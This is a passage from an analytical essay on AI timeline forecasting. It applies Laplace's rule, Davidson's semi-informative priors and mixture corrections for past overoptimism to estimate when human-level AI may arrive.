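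How much a forecast should change also depends on the forecaster's initial beliefs. Someone in 1956 might have considered two rates of arrival equally likely, one with a median of 20 years and the other with a median of 70. By the end of 2026, that person should put 85% on the slower rate. Their overall median has moved from about 35 years away to about 58, and their estimated chance of arrival in the coming year has fallen from 2.2% to 1.3%, although neither rate has changed.

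*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan's 1963 work with introducing this effect. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that the hazard rate of a mixture of exponentials falls towards the lowest rate in the mixture. So a forecaster can consistently say "twenty years away" every time only if they are certain of the rate. If they have any doubt about it, they should give a slightly longer interval each time, unless there is other evidence of progress.

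### Laplace's rule

Two possible rates are an arbitrary choice. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed for every rate at once when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, his method assumes that the chance of success in any one year, $p$, is constant but unknown, and that before work began every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of $n$ failed years in a row is then

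$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance of $n+m$ failed years is $1/(n+m+1)$ by the same calculation. Dividing it by the chance of the first $n$ failures gives the chance that the next $m$ years also fail:

$$P(\text{no arrival in the next } m \text{ years}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

With $n = 70$, the chance of no human-level AI by the end of 2050 is $71/95$, or about 75%. By the end of 2100 it is $71/145$, or about 49%. The median is 71 years away, in 2097. An exponential curve with the same median behaves very differently later on:

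| Years from now | No arrival yet, constant known rate | No arrival yet, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 88% |
| 71 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 14% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 7% |

Laplace's rule produces a fat right tail even though it assumes a constant rate, because that rate is unknown. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that each possible rate has its own exponential curve, and the forecast is the average of all of them. After a long wait, the curves for high rates have almost reached zero, so the average consists almost entirely of the curves for low rates. The same happens with a lump of radioactive material whose half-life is unknown. The longer an observer waits for a decay, the longer they should expect to keep waiting, because their estimate of the half-life rises while the material stays the same.

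The tail stays fat only if the forecaster takes seriously a yearly chance of arrival very close to zero. Setting a minimum of 0.5% a year would cut the chance of no arrival in another 500 years from 12% to about 1%. Setting a maximum matters much less: a cap of 5% a year would raise the chance of no arrival by 2050 only from 75% to 76%, because seventy years of failure have already made higher rates implausible. The case for a fat tail therefore depends on whether human-level AI might be extremely hard to build. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but it does not set a minimum yearly chance of building it.

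Laplace's rule also puts more probability on the next few years than the exponential curve does, because its estimated rate is highest now and can only fall. It gives a 12% chance of arrival within ten years, compared with 9%. MIRI's *New Paper* describes an analysis in which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen used a similar curve to predict when people would know how much more progress AGI needed, or when AI would "start taxiing to the runway". They concluded that a fat-tailed curve should lead people to put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than, for instance, a bell curve with the same median would.

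### Years, decades or months

A defect of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrated this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want to estimate the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets $2/3$. The other counts ten separate years and gets $11/21$, or 52%. Their answers differ because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gave it 9%.

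The same thing happens with AI. For seventy more years without it, the rule gives 67% if the past seventy years are one trial, 53% if they are seven decades, and 50.4% if they are seventy years. With $N$ trials per year, the chance of no arrival in the next $t$ years after $T$ years of failure is

$$\frac{NT+1}{N(T+t)+1}$$

As the trials get shorter, $N$ grows and the two extra ones stop mattering. The result approaches

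$$\frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/T}$$

Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula. It has the same shape as the slower of the two curves with a 20-year median, but with 70 in place of 20. It gives a 74% chance of no arrival by 2050 and a 49% chance of none by 2100, so the correction makes almost no difference after seventy years, though it would have mattered a great deal in 1957.

Sevilla and Erdil also derived the formula from a simplified version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to simpler programs. But they warn that both derivations in effect add one imaginary success to the record, which makes very low rates artificially unlikely. If there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait, the formula will predict arrival too early until there have been enough failures to outweigh this bias.

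### What someone should have believed in 1956

There was good reason to expect a long wait for AGI, but Laplace's rule, taken literally, gives the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building it in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Even Simon was less optimistic than that. Davidson pointed out that if the rule's starting probability is too high, its estimate will still be too high after updating on the failures, because only the failures have lowered it.

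He therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is $1/N$, and the forecaster learns from failure at the same pace as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the year after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$. The next table applies the formula to the end of 2026, counting from 1956.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027 | No AGI by 2050 | No AGI by 2100 |
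|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 75% | 49% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 120 | 83% | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 88% | 70% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 94% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 98% | 94% |

Seventy years without AGI changes an optimist's forecast enormously but hardly affects a pessimist's. Someone who now thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving by 2050 can't have learned this from those seventy years. According to Davidson, they must have already expected, before anyone started work on AGI, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

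Choosing $N$ is the hard part. Davidson looked at several reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but this list leaves out the projects that failed. He got 1 in 50 from a generous view of this class and 1 in 300 from a cautious one. Technologies that transformed work and society suggested less than 1 in 130, because there have been so few of them. Mathematicians had been solving famous conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. This class had the best data but resembled AGI the least. He settled on 1 in 300, within a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all the arguments for it "fairly weak".

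When *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that AGI had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The objection is partly about wording. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 means the same as a median wait of 299 years from 1956, and a forecaster who counted in months would choose a smaller first chance and get practically the same answer. But the reader was right that the first-year chance is a judgement, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

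The start date matters less. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, his probability of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, was 4.8% for a start in 2000, 4.2% for 1956 and 2.3% for 1650. Even a start in 5000 BC could be justified by arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Because most of the years before 1956 saw little technological progress, they add only about 140 years' worth of failure if each year counts in proportion to its progress.

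A more serious objection is that the yearly chance can't have been constant, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI needs several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rose slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years, when success was very unlikely, to later ones. These figures assume we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If we know that two are missing and Laplace's rule applies to each separately, the chance of completing both by 2036 is 4%, compared with 20% for completing one. Knowing a little about what AI still lacks can therefore change the forecast more than seventy years without AGI does.

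### Counting effort instead of years

Researchers did far more work on AI in 2026 than in 1966, so it seems wrong to count each year as one failed trial. Davidson repeated his calculation with two measures of effort. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have ever spent on AI. In the other, it is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

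The researcher version is easy to reproduce. Davidson assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI had grown by about 11%, judging by the number of published papers. AI therefore gets through

$$\frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.043} \approx 2.5$$

times as many trials a year as a typical field. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more chances. With a median of 299 ordinary years at the start, the chance of success by 2036 is $40/(299+159+40)$, or 8%, which is double the figure for calendar years. Computing power was growing faster still, so the same method gave even higher figures:

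| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then combined the three measures, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (plausible range 5% to 35%).

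These figures describe what someone should have believed at the end of 2020, before considering how capable AI systems were. Davidson's figure for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. He thought at the time that considering capabilities should lower the near-term probability further, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today the capabilities of AI systems are evidence for earlier dates.

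His assumptions about computing power also look cautious now. His more conservative case for 2036 allowed a $100 million training run on chips a hundred times as cost-effective, which is about 2,200 times the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Sarma and colleagues report growth of four to six times a year, and at that rate computing power would reach 4,000 to 47,000 times its 2020 level by the end of 2026. If AGI has still not arrived, more trials have failed than he expected, but new ones are also happening faster.

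Counting effort thins the right tail while effort is growing. With the same assumptions as before, the chance of no AGI by 2100, as seen from the end of 2026, is 83% if calendar years are the trials and 72% if researcher-years are. How far the tail thins depends on how quickly the yearly chance rises. Ord shows that if it has risen in proportion to the time since the start, by an unknown factor, the tail is still fat but falls with the square of the elapsed time:

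$$P(\text{no arrival in the next } t \text{ years}) \approx \left(\frac{70}{70+t}\right)^2$$

This gives a 55% chance of no arrival by 2050 and 24% by 2100, with a median 29 years away. If the yearly chance grows exponentially, the fat tail disappears. For example, suppose each researcher-year is a separate trial and the total grows by 11% a year. The chance of no arrival in the next $t$ years is then about $1.11^{-t}$, so the median is always less than seven years away. Davidson rejected this version because it would give the same forecast after a thousand years of failure. Economic studies also suggest that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, which is why he counted percentage increases instead.

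No field can grow by 11% a year for ever, though, and once growth stops, counting effort has the opposite effect on the tail. Each new 1% increase in total researcher-years then takes longer than the one before. Davidson compared the two ways of counting, assuming that the number of researchers grows by about 13% a year until 2100 and then stays level:

| Years since 1956 | No AGI yet, counting calendar years | No AGI yet, counting researcher-years |
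|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 40% |
| 600 | 33% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 32% |

If researchers haven't succeeded when growth stops, the wait could be very long. For plans that cover the next century, the relevant part of the tail is the thinner part.

### Many failed predictions, one fact

The calculations so far have used only the seventy years without human-level AI, not the failed predictions. Nearly all of those predictions failed because human-level AI did not arrive during that period, so adding each one as further evidence would count the same fact repeatedly.

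Good's 1962 forecast was for 1978, Simon's 1960 forecast was for 1980, Minsky's expired in 1997, and Moravec's expired in 2010. If the median wait in 1956 was 20 years, the chance of no human-level AI by these four dates was 47%, 44%, 24% and 15%. The chance that all four forecasts fail is also 15%, because if human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, it had not arrived by the three earlier dates either. Multiplying the four numbers, as if the failures were independent, gives 0.8%. That would make a 20-year median seem almost impossible and the evidence against it look twenty times as strong as it is.

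The same applies to the 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found in their database. The single fact that human-level AI did not exist in 2012 refuted them all. Several more have expired since then, including Kurzweil's for 2019, but together they add only the evidence of another fourteen years without human-level AI, which favours a 70-year median over a 20-year one by 1.4 to 1.

The failed predictions contain some information about forecasters. If a hundred weather forecasters predict sunshine for the same Saturday and it rains, they probably shared a mistake, and it is worth finding out what it was. But measuring how often they are wrong requires checking their forecasts for many different days. For AI, this means looking at forecasts of other technologies, or at milestone forecasts, which at least concern separate events. Another fifty old predictions of human-level AI would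 show more precisely what people expected, but would not add a second outcome to compare with their expectations.

### Errors that are still growing

Another way to use the record is to divide the actual wait by the predicted one. If the actual wait was typically three times as long as predicted, a forecaster could multiply a current interval by three. But human-level AI has not arrived, so the time elapsed so far gives only a lower bound on each ratio. Statisticians call such data censored. The table shows the ratios for two possible arrival dates.

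| Forecast | Predicted interval | Ratio so far (at least) | Ratio if AI arrives at the end of 2030 | Ratio if it arrives at the end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 20 years | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Minsky, 1967 | 30 years | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Median of the 1972 survey | 50 years | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 22 years | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
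| Kurzweil, 2005 | 24 years | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Kurzweil's ratio is 0.9 because 21 of the 24 years he forecast have passed, not because his forecast was too late. If the wait continues, treating 0.9 as his final ratio would make the typical ratio too low.

The ratios also can't show whether forecasters have improved, because later forecasts have had less time to go wrong. A forecast of human-level AI in twenty years has a ratio of at least 3.3 if it was made in 1960, but at least 1.3 if it was made in 2000.

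The old forecasts also can't set an upper limit on the right multiplier. Suppose Simon should have given a median of $20r$ years instead of 20. If the arrival rate is constant, the chance that human-level AI would not have arrived in the 66 years since then is $2^{-66/(20r)}$. That is 10% for $r = 1$, 50% for $r = 3.3$, 80% for $r = 10$ and 98% for $r = 100$. A larger multiplier always fits better, so the best fit is that human-level AI never arrives. Any finite multiplier must therefore be based partly on something other than the old forecasts, such as a judgement about how long hard technologies take or evidence about how close current systems are to human level.

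## Applying the correction to a current forecast

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives human-level AI a median of 2030, with a 5% chance that it arrives after 2050 and a 1% chance that it arrives after 2100. If $t$ is the number of years from the end of 2026, one curve for the chance of no arrival comes close to all three figures:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/4)^{1.6}}$$

The curve also gives probabilities for the dates between them, such as a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. It falls as a power of $t$, so its right tail counts as fat even though the tail holds very little probability.

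Most published forecasts have more late probability than this one:

| Forecast | Event | Median | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | Human-level AI | 2030 | 5% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | Over 10% | Not given |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | Over 10% | Over 10% |
| Researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | Just under 50% | Over 20% |
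| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 2057 | About 60% | 20% |

Kokotajlo's forecast is the closest match to the illustrative curve. In the breakdown by American presidential term in Ord's essay for Forethought, 76% of the forecast's probability falls before January 2037, compared with 81% for the curve. The two differ mainly after that date. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues are much earlier than either, with at least a 35% chance of arrival before 2028, compared with 10% on the curve.

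### Stretching every wait

One way to correct the forecast is to multiply every waiting time by the same factor, which shifts the distribution later and widens it. With a factor of three, the median wait grows from four years to twelve, so the median moves from 2030 to 2038. The 5% chance of arrival after 2050 becomes a 5% chance of arrival after 2098, and the 1% chance of arrival after 2100 becomes a 1% chance of arrival after 2248.

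Simon's 1960 forecast would have needed a correction factor of roughly three so far, but recent forecasts have needed much less. Todd found that company leaders' "six months" meant six to eighteen months, a factor of one to three. Progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027 implies a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, which would move the illustrative median only to between June 2031 and September 2032. In August, Lifland and colleagues applied the same correction to their own scenario, AI 2027, and calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

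The correction should stretch the whole period from the date of the forecast to the predicted arrival. If someone predicted in 2022 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030, a factor of 1.5 turns eight years into twelve and gives 2034. Stretching only the four years that remain in 2026 gives 2032, which assumes that the forecast has been exactly on schedule so far.

Taking the factor from the early forecasts also makes the correction depend on how cautious the forecasters happened to be. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores, and asking whether its conclusion would still hold. If Simon had more cautiously said forty years in 1960, his forecast would have needed a factor of about 1.7 so far instead of 3.3. Human-level AI would be no closer, yet the correction to a forecast made in 2026 would be about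 half as large. A correction based only on the years without human-level AI would stay the same.

### Mixing in the record

The other way is to allow for the possibility that current forecasters know no more about the date than the early ones did. If so, their forecasts are worthless, and only the seventy years without human-level AI are left to reason from. Laplace's rule turns those years into a distribution with 75% of its probability after 2050 and 49% after 2100. Let $w$ be the probability that the old pattern still holds in this sense, and $S_{\text{record}}$ the record-only distribution. The corrected forecast is

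$$S_{\text{new}}(t) = (1-w)\,S(t) + w\,S_{\text{record}}(t)$$

With $w = 10\%$, the chance of arrival after 2050 is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 75\%$, or 12%, and the chance after 2100 is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 49\%$, or about 6%. The table compares the two corrections:

| Forecast | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Median | After 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 50% | End of 2030 | 5% | 1% |
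| Stretched by three | 5% | 15% | End of 2038 | 25% | 5% |
| Mixture, $w = 10\%$ | 23% | 46% | Mid-2031 | 12% | 6% |
| Mixture, $w = 30\%$ | 18% | 37% | Spring 2033 | 26% | 15% |

At $w = 10\%$, the chance of arrival after 2100 is six times the original, but the median moves by only about six months. The mixture lowers the probability of arrival by 2030 by less than five percentage points, and the cumulative probability is rising fast enough then to recover that loss by the middle of 2031.

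The stretch and the 30% mixture give almost the same chance of arrival after 2050, so that figure alone does not distinguish them. But the mixture puts more than twice as much probability before 2031 as the stretch does, and three times as much after 2100. The mixture would need a $w$ of about 50% to move the median as far as the stretch does.

The formula averages probabilities. Adamczewski discusses an alternative, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more influence to extreme probabilities. He points out that an ordinary average hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% when the other forecast is 10%. With a 10% weight on the record, the geometric method would put the chance of arrival after 2100 at 1.6% instead of 6%. That method may suit combining the forecasts of two experts who are both partly right. Here, though, the forecaster is unsure which of two descriptions is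 true, so the ordinary average follows from the rules of probability.

The old pattern might also hold only in part, in which case current forecasts contain real information but are still too early. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight to the stretched forecast. With 60% weight on the original forecast, 30% on the forecast stretched by a factor of three, and 10% on the record, the median is mid-2033, with an 18% chance of arrival after 2050 and a 7% chance after 2100.

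### Setting the weight

Nobody can measure $w$ directly, but it's possible to break it into two easier judgements. One is the starting probability $p$ that the old pattern still holds, before looking at anything recent. The other is the ratio $L$, which is how many times likelier the recent evidence is if the pattern has broken than if it has not. Then

$$w = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)L}$$

With a starting probability of 50% and a ratio of ten, $w$ is $1/11$, or about 9%. Other judgements give these weights:

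| Starting probability | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 80% | 57% | 29% | 12% |

The recent milestone scores support a likelihood ratio above 1, because a field that was still as overoptimistic as in the 1960s should not have been surprised so often by early results. But the ratio is easy to overstate, because the milestones all depend on the general pace of AI progress. Suppose that five milestones arrived early, and that each early arrival is twice as likely if the pattern of overoptimism has broken. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives a ratio of 32. If the correlation between them is 0.5, however, the five results are worth fewer than two independent ones, and the ratio is only about three.

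Accuracy on milestones is also weak evidence of who is right about arrival dates. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the 2025 milestones about equally well, with a slight advantage for the later group that was not statistically significant. One reason is that people who expect the same benchmark results can disagree about what those results imply for human-level AI. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, has argued that human-level AI is decades away, and Epoch AI suggests that people with dates like his may think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

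The causes of the early failures provide stronger evidence. Computers are no longer far too weak, and one training method now works across many subjects. Both facts would be surprising if nothing important had changed since Simon's time. For intellectual work, they might multiply the ratio by another factor of about five.

Evidence from real work points the other way. Naam compares a benchmark-based estimate of the best models' time horizon in September, 26.7 hours, with the companies' internal data. His ratios imply that at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A similar gap between demonstrations and useful work disappointed researchers in the 1970s, so a forecaster might reasonably halve the ratio. The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is hard for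 outsiders to check. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling part.

Multiplying three by five and dividing by two gives 7.5. These are rough judgements, but they suggest a ratio of about ten is near the upper end of what the evidence supports for intellectual work. For HLMI, three seems generous, because most of the evidence doesn't concern physical tasks.

A sceptic might start at 80% and accept a ratio of only three, which makes $w$ 57%. The illustrative forecast then has a median at the end of 2043, with a 45% chance of arrival after 2050 and a 28% chance after 2100. Even this sceptic should keep a 24% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. Someone who believes that deep learning is a break with the past might start at 20% and accept a ratio of 30, which makes $w$ less than 1%. The correction then moves the median by about two weeks and raises the chance of arrival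 after 2050 from 5% to 6%.

The sceptic and the believer are 39 percentage points apart on the chance of arrival after 2050. If they agreed about the recent evidence and both accepted a ratio of ten, their different starting probabilities would still leave them about 18 points apart, at 25% and 7%.

### Mistakes in applying the correction

Many forecasters have already allowed for past overoptimism, so correcting their forecasts again would double-count it. One sign of this allowance is a final forecast that is later or wider than the output of the forecaster's method. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, but he gave 2030 because the model might have unknown flaws. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. In August 2026, his colleague Brendan Halstead thought their model was too confident about the arrival of an automated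 coder. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead lowered the model's probability of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Halstead's cuts had about the same effect as giving the record-only distribution a weight of 13% to 15% in his forecast, although that distribution is for human-level AI and his forecast was for something narrower. If a reader then mixed in another 10%, the total weight on the record would be about 23%. The LEAP experts' forecast needs even less correction. Mixing in 10% of the record-only distribution raises the chance of arrival after 2050 only from 60% to about 61%, and the chance of arrival after 2100 from 20% to 23%.

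The same caution applies to using other people's forecasts. Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast, because well-informed people disagree so much. Giving the LEAP experts a quarter of the weight and the illustrative forecast the rest would put the chance of arrival after 2050 at 19%. But the experts presumably know about the early failures too, so a forecaster who includes their views and also applies the full record correction would partly correct for those failures twice.

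Another easy mistake is to count the old failed predictions again one by one, although the record-only distribution already allows for them. Suppose someone with a $w$ of 9% treats the failed predictions of Simon, Good, Minsky and Moravec as four separate pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds that the pattern still holds. Their $w$ rises to 62%, and their chance of arrival after 2050 roughly quadruples to 48%. A weight that rises as more failed predictions are listed is a sign of this mistake.

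Recent forecasts have mostly erred by predicting AI progress too late, including some from the researchers who are supposed to be too optimistic. Some arguments for a large correction leave these out and cite no forecasts after Kurzweil's. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, when AI could arguably already do this, they predicted 2025.

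Forecasters can also overreact to recent surprises. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for that result was 5 to 66 hours. In November METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, though on a new and harder set of tasks. That is not far above her original median, so her January forecast may have been better than she thought in March.

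Mixing definitions produces forecasts that nobody believes. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists *forecasting very different things while using the same words* as one error. A forecaster would make it by taking a median of 2030 from Metaculus and a long tail from the researchers' answers about the full automation of labour. 80,000 Hours points out that the Metaculus question itself requires robotic skills, which could delay its resolution, but does not require AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

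The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its definitions. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a late arrival caused by a treaty would not show that the forecasts were overoptimistic. If the illustrative forecast made the same assumption, allowing for a 10% chance of an immediate ten-year pause would lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 from 50% to 45%. The 10% mixture lowers that chance by about the same amount, but it raises the chance of arrival after 2050 to 12%, compared with only 6% for the possible pause.

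The last common mistake is to treat a wider distribution as a later one. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 researcher survey produced a distribution with a later median than the survey team's but less probability in the far tail. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median respondent's probability for each year, whereas the team had averaged the probabilities. His combined median was 2073, 26 years later than the team's date for HLMI, but his curve reached 80% in 2103, seven years before theirs.

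The confusion is worst when someone summarises a forecast by its average wait. For the illustrative curve, the average is about eight and a half years. The record-only distribution has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite. Mixing in even 1% of it therefore makes the forecast's average infinite too, while the median moves by only a couple of weeks. A planner who saw only the average would drop every plan for arrival within the next five years, although the chance of arrival in that time had hardly changed.

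### Widening in both directions

Neither correction is quite what Armstrong and Sotala recommended. They concluded that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction", and did not recommend a later date. The mixture does increase uncertainty, but it takes a little probability from the early years. To follow their advice more literally, a forecaster can keep the median and spread the rest of the distribution out on both sides, for example by changing the exponent in the illustrative curve from 1.6 to 1:

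$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+t/4}$$

This curve has the same shape as the formula Sevilla and Erdil recommend, with a median of 4 years instead of 70. It gives a 14% chance of arrival after 2050 and 5% after 2100, nearly the same as the 10% mixture. But the median stays at the end of 2030, and the chance of arrival during 2027 doubles from 10% to 20%.

The choice between this curve and the mixture depends on which errors the forecaster expects. If they worry only that the old overoptimism persists, the extra probability belongs on late dates. If they also take the underestimates of 2025 and 2026 seriously, they have a reason to put some of it on 2027 too.
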